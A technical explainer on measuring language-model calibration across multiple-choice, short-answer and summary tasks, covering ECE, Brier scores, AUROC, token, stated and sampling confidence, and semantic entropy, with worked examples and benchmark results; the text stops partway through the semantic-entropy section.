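# Comparing the calibration of language models across multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and summarisation

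## What does calibration mean, and what must be fixed before it can be measured?

A language model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. If only fifty are, the model is overconfident, and its numbers will mislead anyone who relies on them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed the same problem in weather forecasting, where a "70% chance of rain" is useful only if it rains on about 70% of such days. Everybody can agree afterwards whether it rained, but whether people can agree that a language model's output is correct depends on the task.

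The fact that climbers first reached the summit of Mount Everest in 1953 can come up in three kinds of task. An exam can offer four dates (1921, 1924, 1953, 1963), and the model picks a letter. A user can ask for the year, and the model writes "1953", "29 May 1953", or a sentence about Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay that includes the year. Or a user can ask for a five-sentence summary of a long article on Himalayan climbing that mentions the year. The summary might include the year, get it wrong or leave it out, and it will also contain a dozen other claims, each of which could be right or wrong. Whether the model's confidence is calibrated has a fairly definite meaning for the exam question, but for the summary it isn't obvious what the confidence would be about.

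### An answer, a confidence score and a label

Measuring calibration requires an answer, a confidence score for that answer, and a *correctness label*, which is the grade (usually 0 or 1) that the confidence should predict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard formulas stay the same from task to task. The difficulty of obtaining the confidence score and the label varies.

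| | Four-option question | Short-answer question | Summary of an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | One letter | A phrase or sentence, in any wording | Several sentences with many claims |
| Confidence score | Can attach to the letter | Should cover every wording of the same answer | Covers the whole text, or each claim separately |
| Correctness label | Compare the letter with the key | Decide whether the wording means the same as a reference answer | Decide how good the summary is, often a matter of degree |

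Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, define much the same scheme more generally. A model produces an answer, a "verifier" gives the question and answer a score between 0 and 1, and a confidence function gives the same pair another score between 0 and 1. Calibration means that the two scores agree on average. In principle, this covers all three versions of the Everest fact, but their examples have a clear pass or fail, such as matching an option letter or running code.

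The answer is listed as a separate ingredient because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, and its confidence depends on whether it has an answer yet. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models gave before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the "before" scores separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (0.50, where 1 is perfect), while the "after" scores reached 0.79. The improvement was much smaller for factual recall.

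The confidence score itself can come from several places. *Token confidence* comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words or letters of its answer. *Stated confidence*, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Sampling confidence* is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree with each other. (Agreement is not correctness: a model can repeat the same wrong year twenty times.)

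A model's measured calibration can depend heavily on which confidence score is used. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested one Qwen model on 1,500 short factual questions. Its calibration error was 0.25 with sampling confidence, but 0.70 or more with either stated confidence or *P(True)*, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The same model also graded the answers, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A claim that a model is badly calibrated should therefore name the confidence score used.

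### From the definition to a number

Write $q$ for a level of confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every $q$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q.$$

In words, a fraction $q$ of the answers with confidence $q$ are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave essentially this definition for classifiers, where "correct" means that the predicted class is the true one. They also noted that nobody can compute the left-hand side directly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite test will rarely contain many answers with *exactly* the same confidence.

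The usual way round this is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is then the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

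A small invented example shows the mechanics. Ten answers have these confidence scores: 0.95 (right), 0.95 (right), 0.90 (wrong), 0.80 (right), 0.60 (right), 0.60 (right), 0.50 (wrong), 0.50 (wrong), 0.30 (right) and 0.10 (wrong). With three bins of equal width:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
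| 1/3 to 2/3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14, so the confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. Overall confidence (0.62) and overall accuracy (0.60) differ by only 2 points because the model is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the bottom one, and these errors largely cancel. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the signed difference.

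A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, like the top bin here at (0.90, 0.75), and points above it indicate underconfidence, like the bottom bin at (0.20, 0.50). Guo and colleagues warn that the plain diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, and in this example the point farthest from the diagonal represents only two.

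The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Dividing the same ten answers into two equal bins lowers it to 0.06, while dividing them into ten raises it to 0.38. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, but *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes sensitivity to binning as one of the most frequent complaints about ECE in general. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1, and Hao and colleagues use fifteen bins that each hold the same number of answers. ECEs from papers that use different bins are therefore not quite the same quantity, even on the same task.

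The *Brier score* avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence score $p_i$ and its label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. The ten answers above score 0.2175, and the single wrong answer with confidence 0.90 contributes more than a third of that. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being correct.

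ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate that guessing blindly among four options, with 25% confidence each time, gives a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models they tested on 200 multiple-choice questions did worse. They also stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, since that model and the best-calibrated one both scored 0.103. The Brier score reflects more than calibration, because it also rewards a model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

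### Calibration without any ability to flag mistakes

That second ability is called *discrimination*, and its usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

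Now suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.60 to all ten answers, regardless of the question. They all fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60.

| Confidence scores | ECE (three bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant has the lowest ECE, at exactly zero. On new questions, the accuracy would differ slightly from 0.60, so the ECE would be almost zero. But nobody could use the constant to decide which answers to check. The Brier score correctly ranks it lower, but only by a small margin.

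*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to bring its error rate down to 5% would also withhold 52% of its correct answers. In the studies the paper reviews, AUROC on factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers.

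Conversely, a model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 has a perfect AUROC, but its calibration is terrible if half its answers are wrong.

Researchers disagree about which property deserves priority. Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. The choice depends largely on how the confidence score will be used. Someone who acts on "90% sure" needs about 90% of such answers to be correct, while someone who sends the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer mainly needs a good ranking. With some labelled examples, *recalibration* can improve scores that are on the wrong scale, but the common methods leave the ranking more or less unchanged, so they can't help a model that gives every answer the same score. It is sensible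 to report both calibration and discrimination, as *Beyond Calibration* does with ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

These numbers also depend on the questions, not only on the model. Matta and colleagues give an extreme case in which keeping only the wrong answers from a perfectly calibrated set leaves confidence scores that are badly miscalibrated. Calibration changes across less contrived subsets too. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they were overconfident on average, with stated confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but ten of the 11 were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. All three sets are multiple choice, so format doesn't explain the difference. If a model looks worse calibrated on short answers than on multiple-choice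 questions, the cause might therefore be the free-form format or just harder questions.

### Why anyone wants a single comparison

People use the same systems for several of these tasks. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information, while six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found both uses among people who get news from chatbots, with 42% asking follow-up questions and 34% asking for summaries. Four-option questions presumably make up little of this traffic, but calibration is easiest to measure on them, so it matters whether a good result there carries over to open-ended questions and summaries.

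Developers currently offer little help with that. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found no calibration results in any. (They describe this as an illustration, not a full survey.)

Some automated systems use confidence to decide when to *abstain*, that is, to give no answer. Others are *cascades*, in which a small, cheap model answers first and the system passes the query to a stronger model if the first model's confidence falls below a threshold. *UCCI* (2026) gives a proof of when such a threshold minimises cost, provided the score is a calibrated probability of error. In practice the scores are usually not calibrated, and according to Dou's *Conformal Cascade* (2026), engineers have to retune the threshold for every pair of models and every subject area. The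 routing system in *RouteNLP* (2026) needs 500 calibration examples for each task at each level of the cascade. If a confidence of 0.8 meant the same thing on an exam question, a short answer and a summary, much of that tuning would be unnecessary.

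## How is calibration measured when the answer is a letter?

When the answer is a letter, a model's confidence is as easy to obtain as the correctness of its answer, because the model assigns a probability to every *token* (the unit of text it produces at each step) that it could write next. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early large study of calibration, used this format. The study showed the model the lettered options and measured only the probability of each letter, so each option was represented by a single token.

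### From four letters to one confidence score

Take the Everest question with its four dates. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the measurement goes as follows:

1. Read the probability that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token.
2. Divide each of the four by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Take the option with the largest result as the model's answer, and that result as its confidence.
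4. Compare the letter with the key, and record 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, if $p_k$ is the raw probability of option $k$ and there are $K$ options,

$$P_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_k P_k.$$

With some invented numbers:

| Option | Raw probability | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| A (1921) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B (1924) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C (1953) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
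| D (1963) | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | – |

The model's answer is C, its confidence is 0.70 and its label is 1. A few thousand such pairs of confidence and label are enough to compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

Step 2 can go badly wrong without anyone noticing, because it produces normal-looking numbers even when the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked the model to forecast how many readers out of 100 would get it right, choosing from five permitted numbers. On one item, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on "A", because it was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a total probability of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Normalising those tiny probabilities still produced a forecast, and across three Qwen3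 models such forecasts predicted the readers' success no better than chance.

The remedy is to add up the raw probabilities before dividing. Guo, Zhang and colleagues treat a median total below 0.5 as a failure, and the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) sets a stricter threshold of 0.99. The score can still be useful when the total is low. In another of the Qwen3 tests, "true" and "false" together had almost no probability, but the normalised score still had an AUROC of 0.66. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the treatment of the space before the letter changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the models' ranking.

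The steps above score only the top option's probability, but some researchers pool all $K$ options and treat each as a separate prediction. (Kadavath and colleagues pool them in their calibration charts and use the top option for their ECE.) Suppose a model always gives its top option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the top option is right 70% of the time. The ECE for the top option is 0.27. In the pooled version, a quarter of the predictions have a gap of 0.27 and the rest have a gap of 0.09, because each of the other three options is right 10% of the time. The pooled ECE is therefore 0.135, half the ECE for the top option.

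### When there are no letter probabilities to read

Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to compare token and stated confidence because GPT-5 mini doesn't provide token probabilities.

A deeper problem arises when the model reasons in writing before it answers. If it concludes "therefore the answer should be C", the next letter is almost certain to be C, however weak the argument was, so the letter's probability mostly reflects whether the model will copy its own conclusion. For this reason, Michael and colleagues moved their planned comparison of token probabilities with the correct answers to an appendix.

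In their main method, they ask the model to state a probability for every option. They divide each number by the sum if the total isn't 1, as with token probabilities, and take the option with the highest number as the answer. If several options tie for first place, the model gets partial credit.

Asking about every option makes a large difference. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared several ways of asking on three multiple-choice sets, two of them medical:

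| What the model states | Qwen3-4B ECE | Qwen3-4B AUROC | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence, for its chosen answer | 0.425 | 0.658 | 0.263 | 0.648 |
| A confidence for every option, with no constraint on the sum | 0.391 | 0.629 | 0.223 | 0.680 |
| The same, divided by the sum afterwards | 0.145 | 0.645 | 0.109 | 0.750 |
| A confidence for every option, with an instruction to make them add up to 1 | 0.202 | 0.670 | 0.136 | 0.760 |

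Listing the options alone helped a little. Dividing by the sum, which the researcher does after the model has answered, cut the ECE by half or more. This is partly because overconfident models assign too much confidence in total, so the division lowers their numbers. But GPT-4.1's AUROC also rose, from 0.68 to 0.75, which a uniform reduction couldn't achieve. The confidence in the other options therefore seems to carry information about whether the top choice is right. Wang and colleagues add that the division improved calibration only on the harder tasks.

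In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four options separately. When the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how they asked. Only one of the four options can be right, so these confidences were incoherent, and normalising them to add up to 100% would have hidden that.

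The evidence doesn't clearly favour either letter probabilities or stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found that the two methods had similar ECEs for GPT-4o and two Llama models, with stated confidence slightly ahead. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on nine subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Stated confidence usually had a slightly better Brier score, and rewording the prompt changed it little. The gap was clearest in law, where stated confidence scored about 0.46 for four of the five prompts and the letter probability scored 0.55 or worse.

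### What the list of options contributes

The normalised probabilities of $K$ options average $1/K$, so the largest, which is taken as the model's confidence, is at least $1/K$, or 0.25 with four options. Random guessing also has an expected accuracy of $1/K$, so a model with no information about the answers can be perfectly calibrated by giving every option equal probability. Free-form questions have no such minimum, and someone who has no idea who first climbed a mountain should have close to zero confidence in any name they give.

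On questions where a model performs at chance, its accuracy is $1/K$ and the floor keeps its average confidence at or above $1/K$, so the model can be calibrated or overconfident but not underconfident. This creates a small mechanical bias towards overconfidence on hard questions.

(All of this holds for normalised probabilities. A model that states a single number for its chosen answer can go below the floor if it likes.)

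Baselines also move with the number of options. A guesser with a confidence of $1/K$ has an expected Brier score of $\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$:

| Options | Lowest possible top confidence | Accuracy from guessing | Brier score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.0475 |

A model that guesses at random on a ten-option test and reports 10% confidence in each answer gets a Brier score of 0.09. The best models on the four-option questions of ConfidenceBench scored 0.103, which is worse. Brier scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable without some adjustment.

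Guessing also makes a model more likely to pick the right letter than to know the answer. If a model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, it should get about $0.60 + 0.40/4 = 70\%$ right. An average confidence of 0.70 then matches its accuracy on the letters, but is 10 points higher than the share of questions it could have answered without seeing the options.

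That calculation assumes that the options give nothing away, and they often do. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right option *without seeing the question*. They tested it on questions that they had kept out of the training:

| Test | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
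|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has six more wrong options per question than MMLU, which were meant to help make it harder. They lowered chance accuracy by 15 points, but shortcut accuracy is slightly higher than on MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a language model are easier to tell from the correct answer.

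Like the constant 0.60 in the earlier example, a confidence of 0.41 on every MMLU-Pro question would give the trained model an ECE of about zero, even though it doesn't see the questions. This measurement is valid, since 41% of the model's letters are correct. But the confidence is the chance that one option beats the others on this particular list. Because the list supplies some of the evidence, the number can't be carried over to questions asked without one.

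Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with only the options, so ordinary models may not get 41% this way. A model that is also given the question needn't use the shortcut at all. The experiment shows how much information the options contain. How much of that information affects a given model's confidence is unknown, and I don't think we can work it out from any of the benchmark results below.

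Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration depends on the answer options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. The model then has to judge whether the remaining answers are right in absolute terms, which is much closer to what an open-ended question requires.

### Two recent benchmarks

ConfidenceBench (July 2026) tries to avoid some of these problems by using 200 private questions that one person wrote without a language model's help. There are fifty in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each of 15 models three times, asking for a letter and a single probability from 0 to 100. They told the models that 25 means a random guess. A volunteer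 answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
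| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| Guessing with 25% confidence (expected) | 25% | 0.1875 | 0 |

The overall spread in scores is the most informative result, much more so than the small differences at the top. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly stated confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether it was right, while Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when it was more confident. The two leading models' Brier scores varied by 0.006 to 0.012 between runs, so neither has clearly beaten the single volunteer.

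On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25%, as the prompt suggested for a guess, but they were right far more often than that, which made them underconfident on questions that nobody was supposed to be able to answer. Perhaps some kiosk colours are more common than others, or the true answers looked more natural than the invented ones. Either way, the options seem to have contained clues to the answers, even though the test's author took care to avoid this.

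Refusals also complicate the scores, and GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time overall. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. This is better than dropping refusals, which would reward models for refusing hard questions. However, most refusals on the book questions were about copyright, and the scoring treats a refusal to quote a novel as an admission of uncertainty.

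The broadest survey is older. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and reported ECE beside AUROC for three confidence scores. One was a stated number. Another came from a separate model that read the response and judged how much it hedged ("probably", "might"). The third was a token confidence, but *not* the letter probability described above. For a response of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, it is

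$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)\right),$$

the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens, including those in the explanation. It measures how predictable the whole text was, so its ECE shouldn't be set beside one from letter probabilities.

The hedging score did best on average, by roughly 10% on both measures. For that score, ECE and AUROC were also nearly uncorrelated across the models, and two entries show how far apart they can be:

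| Hedging score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.064 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.356 | 0.763 |

Phi-4-reasoning looks well calibrated largely because it is nearly always right and expresses high confidence, but its hedging is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Qwen3-0.6B is far too confident, yet its confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues attribute this to small models failing to follow the instructions, since the judge gives such responses low confidence and they are usually wrong.

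Tao and colleagues also argue that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good confidence scores, which I find plausible, but their main example doesn't support this. They describe Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode as only moderately accurate (67%) and excellent at estimating its uncertainty, but their full results give it an accuracy of 88%, among the highest in the study. They also drop every response from which they can't extract both an answer and a confidence score, 17% of responses on average, which probably makes the models that follow instructions badly look better than they are.

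Sampling confidence is easy to compute in this format, since two answers agree when they have the same letter. In a smaller comparison, Tao and colleagues measured it by drawing ten extra responses per question from Qwen3-32B. ECE was 0.08, against 0.15 for their token confidence and 0.23 for the model's stated confidence, and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.82.

### Instruction tuning and the chat format

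In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities for answer letters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and that calibration improved with model size. These were *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. The models that people use have also gone through *instruction tuning*, which trains them to follow requests and give answers that people like. They also receive their input in a *chat template*, which marks who is speaking.

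Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects. They took six open models, each with a base and a tuned version, and read the letter probabilities on MMLU:

| ECE on MMLU | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
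| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Tuning does most of the damage, and the template adds a little. Accuracy went the other way, rising by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they pool all four options, but the numbers look like top-option ECEs. A model that was certain every time and right 58% of the time, as Gemma 3 4B was, would have a pooled ECE of 0.21 and a top-option ECE of 0.42.)

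Tao and colleagues conclude the opposite, that tuning improves calibration for all three of their scores, but their results support this only in part. At all six sizes for which they list both versions of Qwen3, the tuned model has the lower ECE for stated confidence, but the base model has the lower ECE for token confidence. At 8 billion parameters, for example, the ECE for token confidence is 0.31 for the base model and 0.36 for the tuned one. The two studies therefore agree more than their abstracts suggest, since in both of them tuning makes token probabilities less calibrated, whether these come from the letter or the whole response. They do conflict on stated confidence, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found was also less calibrated in tuned models. However, they asked about every option, including ones the model would never have picked.

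The same design affects their most interesting finding, an "ownership bias". Models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. On MMLU the difference averaged 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "somewhat high". Moving the answer into the user's message reduced ECE, and a test on GPT-5.2 showed an effect in the same direction. But the design makes three of every four answers wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. The bias looks real, but it is less certain how much moving the answer would improve calibration for answers that a model actually chose.

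Much of the damage to letter probabilities may be repairable. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback became fairly well calibrated after they adjusted a single number, the *temperature* $T$. The adjustment replaces each normalised probability with

$$P_k' = \frac{P_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} P_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution without changing which answer is most likely. In the Everest example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence in C from 0.70 to 0.47.

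The *AnyJev Technical Report* gives newer figures for six open models on tasks with 20 options. Their raw ECEs ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. These fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 after three steps: averaging over rotated orders of the options, correcting for the model's preference for certain labels, and fitting a temperature. Answering their most confident questions first, the models could originally answer between 2% and 28% of the questions before more than 5% of their answers were wrong. The three steps raised that range to between 42% and 52%. Rotation probably accounts for much of this increase, since fitting a temperature barely changes the order of the confidence scores.

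## Where does a confidence score come from when the answer is free text?

When a language model writes a free-text answer, it still assigns a probability to each token. But nobody can list every possible answer, so there is no fixed set of probabilities to add up and divide by, unlike with the four multiple-choice letters. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, which split its probability between them. A longer wording usually has a lower total probability than a shorter one, even if both are true.

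### One answer in several wordings

Suppose that two models answer "What is the capital of France?" with these invented probabilities:

| Model 1 writes | Probability | Model 2 writes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.50 | "Paris" | 0.50 |
| "It is Paris" | 0.25 | "Lyon" | 0.25 |
| "Paris, France" | 0.15 | "Marseille" | 0.15 |
| "Lyon" | 0.10 | "Bordeaux" | 0.10 |

Both models are most likely to write "Paris", with a probability of 0.50. But the first model gives Paris a total probability of 0.90 across three wordings, while the second splits its probability between four cities. A confidence score based only on the top response would be the same for both models.

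Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) conclude in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the Brier score is unworkable for free text, because it would require the total probability of every wording of the correct answer. They report AUROC instead, which needs only a ranking. Their conclusion was too pessimistic, since later researchers have estimated the total by asking the same question many times and counting the correct answers. Other scores need only one response, so they take less compute.

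### The probability of the text itself

The closest counterpart to a letter's probability is the *sequence probability*, which is the chance that the model writes exactly this response. For a response of $N$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x).$$

If the confidence score is the product of the token probabilities and every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.90, a five-token answer 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12. A 200-token answer scores less than one in a billion. Across responses of different lengths, the score therefore mostly measures length.

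The usual correction is *length normalisation*, which takes the $N$th root of the product. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which Tao and colleagues used as token confidence in their survey of 80 models. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it amounts to assuming that long responses are no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes reasonable, but a long response to a question that calls for one word can be a sign of uncertainty. In their tests, normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage and the answers vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two.

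Normalisation can also greatly raise the score of a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes "Lyon" with a probability of 0.20. If it instead writes "The capital of France is Lyon", with a probability of 0.98 for each of the first five words and 0.20 for the last, the sequence probability is 0.18 but the normalised score is 0.75. This is almost four times the score for "Lyon" alone, because the five added words are predictable, even though the answer is the same.

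The geometric mean isn't the probability of any event, so there is no particular reason for it to match accuracy. It might still rank answers usefully, and recalibration could then correct its scale. (Both scores also change with the rest of the prompt, which complicates comparisons between tasks.)

### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) avoids the problem of wording by asking the model whether an answer it has already proposed is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. The confidence score is

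$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}},$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$ are the probabilities of the two possible replies. It doesn't matter how long the answer is or how many other wordings it has, because the model is judging a fixed piece of text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied P(True) to 5,000 TriviaQA questions. They put ten solved examples in the prompt to keep the answers short (the median was two words), then asked GPT-4o mini whether each answer was true. For multiple-choice questions, they used normalised letter probabilities from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so "model confidence" is a different quantity in the two halves of the study. The top letter's probability can't fall below 0.25, while P(True) can fall to zero. Comparing calibration between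 the two formats in such a study would mean comparing different scores and, in this case, different models.

Kadavath and colleagues got encouraging results with P(True) across a range of tasks, and the results improved when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. These predictions worked partly on new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated on them.

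P(True) did worse in later tests. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found that it predicted correctness far less well than their own method, which groups sampled answers by meaning. The comparison may be unfair to P(True), because they used smaller models than Kadavath and colleagues (up to 30 billion parameters instead of 52 billion) and half as many examples in the prompt. But P(True) also depends on token probabilities, which instruction tuning tends to push towards 0 or 1.

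A model can be asked to state its confidence, which requires no access to token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) argued for this method because training on human feedback makes those probabilities less well calibrated. In several closed models of the time, the stated numbers were better calibrated than the probabilities, but the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. Calibration also depended on the wording of the request, and asking for the answer and the confidence together sometimes gave drastically different calibration from asking in two steps.

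*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models still tend to state a few high confidence values whether or not they are right. Reinforcement learning that penalises miscalibration doesn't easily fix this, because training can't reward a model for stating 40% if it never does so, even when 40% would receive a higher reward. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on examples with a wide spread of confidence values improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods the paper tested, without reducing accuracy.

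### Counting answers that mean the same

The remaining approach is sampling confidence, which depends on how often repeated answers agree. With free text, a person or an automated method has to decide which answers count as the same.

Kuhn and colleagues group two responses together if each logically implies the other. They check both directions with a small language model trained to recognise implication. Its input includes the question, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. On 300 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the model was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA.

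They then compute the *semantic entropy*, which measures how spread out the probability is over the groups. If group $c$ has probability $p(c \mid x)$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

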